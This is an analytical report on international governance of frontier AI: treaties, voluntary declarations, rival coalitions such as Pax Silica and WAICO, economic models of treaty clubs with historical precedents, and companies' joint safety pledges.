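The convention covers less of frontier AI than its legal status suggests. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. They may also exempt activities that protect national security. The convention generally does not cover research and development before a system is in use, so a dangerous model still in a company's laboratory could fall outside it.

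The network of AI safety institutes came out of the Seoul summit. Safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, are government bodies that study and test advanced models. A UK government press release described plans for the institutes to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

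Its members have since tested models together, partly to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. In one exercise they tested agents, and in another they tested how models behave in different languages. This work is useful for any future agreement, since countries can hardly agree on a limit to dangerous capabilities if they measure those capabilities differently.

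Several AI safety bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, the American institute became CAISI in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The network kept the same ten members, including the United States, so the new name may have helped to keep Washington in. China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a member.

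### Military AI

Two overlapping efforts deal with military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and almost 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024. China and Russia have not endorsed it. Endorsing countries agree, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, train its users, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

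The other effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China was one of about 30 countries at the summit that did not.

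The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its list of principles, and this time both the United States and China declined. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and supported risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee such weapons, as far as national security allowed.

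The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Signing the voluntary principles would have done little to restrict a country's military, so the refusals suggest that some governments did not want even a political commitment that others could hold against them.

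On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States jointly affirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, including one on refined petroleum and one on the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI.

### The call for control of frontier AI

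Three newer frameworks, including the September call for control, show how divided governments were by the end of 2026. The Finnish president's office lists the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as signatories to the call, instead of those countries' leaders.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also suggest that UN members explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

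A company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not promise laws to do so. Most of them also have no frontier developer to regulate. They could still use access to their markets as leverage, but the call does not mention this.

Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, pointed out that the document gives no reason for the absence of the United States and China. Trump had made the American position clear two days before the launch, when he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, however, welcomed the proposal for an institution, Hindustan Times reported.

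### Pax Silica

The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. Seven countries founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025. They were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). ITIF, an American think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026 in its timeline *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

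Pax Silica is mostly about access to the materials for AI, and much less about AI safety. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations".

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. So fewer than half of Pax Silica's signatories had joined at the launch.

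VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that the signatories are to act together against economic pressure, interrupted supplies and "non-market policies and practices". The declaration covers sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge needed to make it, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power and computer networks. Signatories say they will work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security.

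That last promise is relevant to safety, because stolen model weights could give a criminal group a powerful system without its safeguards, and smuggled chips could let a developer train models without any regulator knowing. But the declaration is mainly about protecting AI from others. As VOA describes them, its provisions do not require anyone to test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

The practical work had barely started when the declaration appeared. Officials in San Francisco discussed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, innovation policy and "superintelligence security and resilience", and what the groups might deliver within six months. Three days later, the Emirati state news agency, WAM, still called the groups "proposed" in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

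European governments were hesitant. Shortly before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that they had complained of vague definitions and a threat to their freedom to regulate. They also disliked the word "superintelligence", which the American government now uses for AI in general. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

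China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. By then, however, Beijing had an organisation of its own.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

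Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. China is the only country named in these reports that has a company at the AI frontier.

This agreement also requires ratification after signing. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had become the first signatory to ratify it, through the Standing Committee of its national legislature. The organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business website Клерк.ру,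 says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

Safety is one of WAICO's several aims. RCC, a body for communications regulators in former Soviet countries, lists WAICO's objectives as more international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe and ethical systems. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source AI. Common standards might eventually include safety tests, but the list does not include inspections or limits on what developers can build. Support for open-source AI could also conflict with safety when a model is dangerous enough to need controls.

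WAICO's appeal to poorer countries is that it promises them access to technology and training. The September call offers access to expertise but has no organisation to deliver it. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, a UA.News article relaying a South China Morning Post report.

The memberships overlap. Kazakhstan signed the September call, joined Pax Silica and became a founding member of WAICO. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Norway and Finland, which launched the call, as members of Pax Silica. It also lists Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the call. These governments evidently saw no conflict between asking for stricter oversight of AI and securing their supply of chips.

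### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss the subject. The resolution scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

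Neither body can regulate anyone, and both must leave military AI aside. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 countries, including China, voted in favour.

The United States voted against the panel, but some American scientists serve on it. The panel depends on information held by frontier developers, most of which are American. It can do useful work without US government support as long as these companies answer its questions. In September Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, Sada El-Balad reported.

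### Do frameworks with both powers ask for the least?

The four frameworks that both the United States and China have joined are voluntary, and none requires a developer or an army to do anything specific. Each of the two treaties in the table is missing one of the two countries. This fits the suspicion that the two countries will only sign the same text if it is weak.

The pattern is weaker than it looks because almost everything in the table is voluntary. China signed the Paris statement and the United States didn't, but the statement was no more demanding than the New Delhi declaration, which both signed. Neither country joined the September call, which is also non-binding. Having more members may also weaken a text, whoever they are, because 60 governments have more objections to accommodate than ten.

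The REAIM summits provide a better comparison because their subject stayed the same while the texts became more concrete. The United States and China both endorsed the general call to action in The Hague, only the United States endorsed the blueprint in Seoul, and neither signed in A Coruña. The content of the texts cannot fully explain this, since the US administration also changed between the last two summits.

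The treaties have legal force but require little of frontier developers. The Council of Europe convention leaves wide exemptions, and WAICO's published functions are mostly about cooperation. A voluntary code can set stricter standards than either. The Hiroshima code, for example, calls for developers to report incidents and protect their models from theft.

Nuclear weapons are an exception. In November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The blueprint contained much the same principle, so China probably did not refuse to endorse it for that reason. It may have objected more to the rest of the text or to the forum.

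## When can a club of states succeed without a major power?

States that want strict AI rules can wait for both the United States and China, or they can form a club without one of them and try to bring it in later. Economists have studied how such clubs grow or collapse since at least the 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind. Diplomats have tried the approach with nuclear tests, missiles, landmines and ozone-depleting chemicals, with mixed results.

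### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

No outside authority can force a state to keep a treaty, so a treaty holds only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) analysed two models of such treaties. In the first, he worked out the membership, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. In the second, countries face the same decision repeatedly and can punish a cheat, but only if they would not rather renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share the resource, the treaty leaves them little better off than they would be without one.

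An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten identical countries each decide how much effort to put into a shared problem. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, and a country that makes *q* units bears a cost of *q*²/2. A country acting alone stops at one unit, because a second would cost it 1.5 and bring it only 1. Treaty members count the benefit to every member, so in a treaty of *m* countries each makes *m* units.

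| Treaty members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no treaty, each country gets 9.5. If all ten joined, each would get 50, but any one of them could then leave, cut its effort from ten units to one and get 81.5 while the other nine kept the treaty. So the treaty shrinks until it has two or three members. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found the same for carbon emissions under similar assumptions. In his model, ten identical countries split into five pairs, and the average carbon price ends up at a fifth of the efficient level.

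Treaties with many members can survive if they ask for little more than the members would have done anyway. But Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) find in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a coalition can start small and become large over time if members cooperate only partly, though there is still a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements and broad, shallow ones. Rival treaties don't seem to help. With many countries, Barrett's result holds for two competing agreements as well as for one, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. This is discouraging for hopes that an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc could together substitute for a global agreement.

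Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes how the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 held its four parties together. Japan and Canada (for which Britain signed) gave up hunting seals at sea, a wasteful method that had nearly wiped out the herds. In return, Russia and the United States gave them a share of the skins taken on land. If one party cheated and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the treaty, returning all four to ruinous competition. This threat was believable because the treaty had only four members, and it would not be believable in a treaty of 60.

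Frontier AI looks more like fur sealing than carbon emissions because two countries build nearly all of it. A pact between those two would be the size that works best in Barrett's models. The September 2026 call for control is backed by 20 countries but no major AI power, so it has the problems of a large group without covering the main developers. The example above also assumes that everyone's efforts add up, which they do not in a weakest-link problem such as the release of dangerous open-weight models.

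### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes making it expensive to stay out of a club. In his account, a club lasts if its members gain more than they pay in dues, can exclude or penalise non-members at little cost to themselves, and do not want to leave.

Members of Nordhaus's climate club would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, by any means they chose, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club on a 15-region model of the world economy, using target prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10%. A region joined if membership raised its income after accounting for climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effect of the tariffs.

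With no tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. With a target of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of 2% or a little more brought in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to get over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and medium tariffs led to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target did.

In one of his examples, the target is $25 and every rich country except the United States has already joined. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

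The failure at $100 matters most for AI. The cost of obeying a rule climbs steeply as the rule gets stricter, but the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. Once a few countries accept the tariff, it also hurts them less, because fewer members are charging it. A club might therefore be able to get everyone to publish safety reports but be unable to get anyone to stop training a model.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. China would almost certainly retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of them during its trade dispute with the United States. Nordhaus presented the club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warned of the danger to the trading system.

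He also argued that the tariff should fall on all goods. Many economists would rather tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, but such duties do little to attract members. American coal plants emit a lot of carbon, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a duty on it would have little effect. A penalty confined to AI products may be similarly weak against a country whose developers mainly serve customers at home.

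### An illustrative AI club

The same reasoning applies to a simple AI example, again with made-up numbers. Complying with a club's safety rules would cost an outside state 2% of the value of its AI sector. Being shut out of what the club controls would cost it 3%. The state joins because complying costs less.

If the outsider can replace 60% of what the club denies it, for example with domestic chips or free models, exclusion costs it only 40% of 3%, or 1.2%. That is less than the 2% cost of complying, so it stays out. The two costs are equal when it can replace a third of what it has lost, since two-thirds of 3% is 2%.

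The club could withhold more, but because the outsider can replace 60% of what is withheld, the package would have to be worth over 5% to the outsider. The club could also relax its rules until they cost the outsider less than 1.2%, or pay it more than 0.8%. The outsider may want some of the safety for its own sake. If it values its own precautions at 1%, the net cost of joining is only 1%, and the 1.2% loss from exclusion is enough to make joining worthwhile.

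Exclusion weakens the club's leverage over time because it creates demand for substitutes. An outsider that could replace only 20% of what the club supplies at first would lose 2.4% by staying out and would want to join. If it expects to reach 60% within a few years, it may prefer to wait. The threat of exclusion is therefore most effective before the club carries it out.

### What could members withhold?

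Advanced chips are the strongest candidate for something a club could withhold, since American companies design the best ones and a few US allies make them or the machines needed to produce them. China's shortage of computing power and its reliance on smuggled chips both suggest that exclusion hurts it. But smuggling and Chinese-made chips reduce the harm, and a ban guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market. In Nordhaus's model, a tariff benefits the countries that charge it, at least when it is small, whereas a chip ban reduces sales for the members' own companies, which will lobby against it.

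Members could also withhold cloud computing, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Cloud providers can see who their customers are and cut them off, whereas chip sellers lose control of a chip once they sell it. Chinese companies already rent capacity abroad, so a cutoff would affect them, but they could move to domestic data centres or to a country outside the club. A government may also refuse to let its companies depend on a service that a rival can switch off.

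Market access is the one benefit that a club without either major AI power could still withhold, and a rich market like the EU's matters to any company that sells AI. Open-weight models weaken this leverage considerably, because a business in Munich can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers without customs detecting it. The club could forbid its companies to use the model, but they would lose a cheap tool while the developer abroad lost little or no revenue.

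Access to the members' best models is worth less for the same reason, though it still has some value. Chinese developers use American models for distillation, and firms that defend computer networks want the best system available. But it is hard to keep a model's answers from a determined rival while selling them to millions of customers.

The signatories of the September call have some leverage over chips because one of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch could in theory refuse to let ASML supply any chipmaker that serves unregulated developers, including American developers. But the machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence.

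These benefits will attract a new member only if joining brings them. The United States restricts chip sales to China to slow Chinese AI, particularly its military uses, and has not offered to lift the restrictions in return for China accepting safety rules. China has no reason to accept a club's rules if it expects the restrictions to remain after it joins.

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

The G7 summit at Evian in June 2026 showed that allies are far from using model access in this way. Days earlier, President Trump, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The company then disabled two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, so it is useful both to banks defending their systems and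 to attackers.

European leaders came to the G7 summit wanting to regain access to advanced American AI models. Participants discussed a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He expected progress in the following weeks.

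The reported scheme would have excluded states as a club does, but it lacked a club's rules. Partners would qualify by having Washington's trust, so China could not have joined by making its models safer. The purpose was to help partners build cyber defences against rivals such as China. Sources told The National that trusted partners should exchange innovations "if you don't want China to catch up".

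The episode proved that the United States can withhold its models, even from its closest allies. But a threat works best when the target knows how to avoid it. An unexplained cut-off mostly gives other countries a reason to find a second supplier, and China was offering to be one. On the last day of the summit, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the organisation that became WAICO, while Chinese companies supplied cheap or free models, as Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*.

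### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a more developed plan for a club. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, by checking whether they had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. Each country's own regulator would deal with its developers, which should make the plan easier to accept for a government that fears foreign inspectors might steal its companies' secrets. Military AI would be exempt.

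Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips and other inputs. The idea comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country doesn't meet them. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same standards.

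Punishing a cheat is usually thankless, so each member would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country which failed to apply them would risk losing its own access. Members would then have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules. The system would depend on a few large markets, however, and if one of them left, others might follow.

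Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the club may have to start small, with "just a few major players". One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists the countries that break them. The G7 founded it in 1989, and China joined in 2007. Banks everywhere feared losing access to the dollar and to Western partners, and neither had an open-source substitute.

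Trager and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods, and open-weight models have since made that problem much bigger. An import ban might still work on cars, medical devices and phones that contain uncertified AI. It would do least to stop the dangerous case of someone downloading a model to commit a crime.

### Nuclear tests and nuclear weapons

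In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. France had tested its first bomb three years earlier, and China was about a year away from testing its own. Both refused to sign. President de Gaulle wanted an independent arsenal and did not take up American hints of technical help. Beijing called the treaty a fraud that protected the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers.

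France and China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. France stopped when it was ready to test underground. By then, Australia and New Zealand had also taken it to the International Court of Justice. The treaty still worked quite well without France and China because the United States and the Soviet Union had produced most of the fallout.

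The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to renounce them. France and China were among the five, yet they stayed out until 1992. France promised from the beginning to behave as if it were a member. China attacked the treaty as discriminatory and changed its position only after the Cold War, when it was also trying to repair its reputation abroad after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 had also reminded the nuclear powers why they might want to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

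France and China gave up few, if any, of their weapons when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel would have had to disarm to join, and none of them has joined. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, a group of supplier countries restricted nuclear exports. India had trouble buying reactors and fuel for decades, but it kept its bombs. In 2008 the suppliers, urged on by Washington, made an exception for India, which shows that a large enough country can sometimes stay outside a club until the members give way.

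### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for drawing in an absent power. It initially required members to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later to phase them out. It also banned members from trading CFCs or products made with them with non-members. From 1993, a country's CFC exports to non-members counted towards its own limit, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol.

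China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. For *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials about what changed. Government agencies had disagreed about whether to ratify. The chemical ministry had only recently set up most of its CFC factories and feared that they would close. The planning commission thought China lacked the money and technology for substitutes. The ministry of light industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to ratify because those companies otherwise could not sell their refrigerators in member countries.

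The ministries decided that China would sign once rich countries agreed to help pay. China had leverage because it was the largest producer of these chemicals in the developing world and could easily have made many more. It joined India in pressing for a fund, which the members created in 1990, and ratified in June 1991. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply.

Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund the main incentive for joining and for keeping the rules. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, but it changed its methods and met the binding limits by 1999 because the money depended on meeting the protocol's requirements. Donors were less reliable. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed, and some experts suspected that rich countries had lost interest once poorer ones had ratified.

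Nordhaus left payments out of his model because members can always form a new majority to divide the money differently. The ozone fund has nonetheless lasted, and members recently agreed to replenish it with almost $1 billion, the largest sum yet, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

The United States stood to gain from banning these chemicals whatever other countries did, so it did not need money or the threat of trade bans to act. FAO cites a 1988 American government estimate that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, and that acting alone would still bring about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. The treaty may therefore have achieved less, beyond what countries would have done anyway, than its fame suggests. For China, however, there is good evidence that money and market access mattered,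 because its officials said so and the government waited until it had the fund.

China held off accepting a 1992 amendment because its farmers relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 1997 members again used a trade measure, banning trade in the chemical with countries that had not accepted the amendment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). China accepted it in 2003, though the prospect of more aid probably mattered at least as much as the ban.

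### Missiles

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. It is an informal club of exporters, with no treaty. China was not a member and was selling missile technology to Pakistan and other countries.

The United States pressured China on its own. In 1991 it restricted sales of satellite parts and fast computers to China, then lifted the measures the following year when China promised to observe the regime's guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993 over further Chinese dealings with Pakistan, and lifted those after China made another promise. China had a good commercial reason to bargain because it wanted to launch American satellites on its rockets. In 2002 China published its own list of controlled missile exports.

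China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members rejected it because they doubted its enforcement of export controls, and it is still not a member. The regime changed China's conduct gradually, with relapses, and only when Beijing valued a sale less than what Washington was withholding.

### Landmines

The convention against anti-personnel landmines went ahead in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Canada and other middle powers wrote it with campaigners, outside the usual UN forum, where any large country could have blocked it. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean border and stayed out when the others refused.

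Members of the Mine Ban Convention could withhold only their approval from a great power. Even so, the United States had almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991 and for years moved closer to the convention's rules. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Because mines harm the people who live near them, a country that cleared its own minefields made its people safer regardless of what Russia did.

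Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention. They did not want to give up a weapon that their most likely enemy was using, and their departure is the clearest case here of a major power outside a treaty weakening its members' commitment.

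### Cyber norms

The UN talks on state behaviour in cyberspace took the opposite approach and included all the adversaries. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and, according to The Indian Express columnist, took about a decade to establish that international law applies online. In 2017 the group deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war. The next year the General Assembly set up two parallel bodies, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 voluntary norms of 2015. A permanent UN forum, also non-binding, has since replaced them.

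The columnist concludes that rivals agree on norms only when all of them take part in the talks, and that a process this slow cannot keep up with AI. The landmine convention qualifies the first point, since its norm had some influence on countries that never took part in it. The second point is harder to dispute, because the process took more than ten years to produce promises that no one enforces.

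### Why outsiders joined, and where AI differs

Absent major powers joined, or at least changed their conduct, when the club offered something they wanted and its rules didn't threaten their main security interests. China gave up CFCs in return for money and export markets, and curbed some missile sales in return for satellites and computers. It accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it could do so as a recognised nuclear power. No reward or penalty on offer was enough when a rule would have deprived a government of a weapon it thought it needed, as with French and Chinese nuclear tests in the 1960s, Indian nuclear weapons and Russian landmines.

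AI safety measures fall on both sides of this line. A major power would give up little by testing models before release or reporting accidents, and a club might well induce it to do both. A limit on how capable its models can become is closer to a limit on weapons, because both the United States and China expect AI to decide their relative military and economic strength.

The successful clubs also included the countries that caused most of the harm at the time. American industry alone used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987. China became the largest producer only later, so the early members could reduce the harm before China joined. An AI club that includes the United States would be in a somewhat similar position. A club without the United States or China could regulate the AI its members buy, but nearly all frontier development would fall outside its rules.

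Substitutes for CFCs helped save the ozone layer. A year before the Montreal Protocol, the American chemical company DuPont said it could have alternatives to the main CFCs on the market within about five years. Industries then replaced CFCs more cheaply than they had predicted, and a refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. Nobody can offer AI developers a harmless substitute for a more capable model unless safety research produces methods that reduce performance only slightly.

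Cheating on an AI agreement would also be easier to hide than cheating on the Montreal Protocol. Scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, by sampling the air, and traced much of it to eastern China. Even so, EIA (2025), a campaign group, says the episode led the protocol's own bodies to identify a range of weaknesses. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air, so investigators would have to look for chips and electricity use. It might be impossible to tell from outside whether a data centre was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

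Clubs have also needed years to bring in a missing major power, and an AI club may not have that long. China joined the ozone agreement after less than four years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty after more than two decades. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only about half a year, and if a developer releases an open-weight model before its government joins the club, no one can recall it afterward.

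## Can a few companies set safety rules for advanced AI?

Governments have struggled to bring both major AI powers into one safety framework, but the companies that build frontier AI are few enough to meet in one room. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six American technology companies met at the White House and signed a common set of safety pledges.

Companies have some advantages over states in setting safety rules together. There are so few of them that each can watch the others closely. They also control training directly, so a company can stop a training run the same day, while a government has to pass a law and then check whether companies obey it. Their engineers use similar methods and often move between companies, which makes it easier to agree on how to test a model.

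A company cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise, except by complaining in public. Nobody elected the heads of AI companies to decide what risks the rest of the world should run. Competition law also restricts what the companies may agree among themselves.

### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and the EU has a similar ban. Competitors can probably agree on how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An agreement to delay their next models is much riskier, because it looks like a cartel restricting supply.

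A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. A society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is dangerous.

Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between companies about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use a common safety standard to agree to do less about safety.

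In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and the others would be told, so that they could pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett thought it promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

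A government can remove that obstacle. Under the Defense Production Act, American companies can get a legal defence for agreements that the government sponsors, as medical suppliers did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety.

### Pledges from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical advice and funds safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum has no Chinese members and cannot order its members to do anything.

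Also in July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. Sixteen companies had signed by the following summer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, so the scores measure only visible compliance, though outsiders can't rely on undisclosed precautions.

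The most demanding pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed it, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit in February 2025, stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

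Three of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments are Chinese. Zhipu AI signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The better-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign. The governments' own declaration at Seoul had no Chinese signatory. Although Zhipu had signed the company commitments, the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military.

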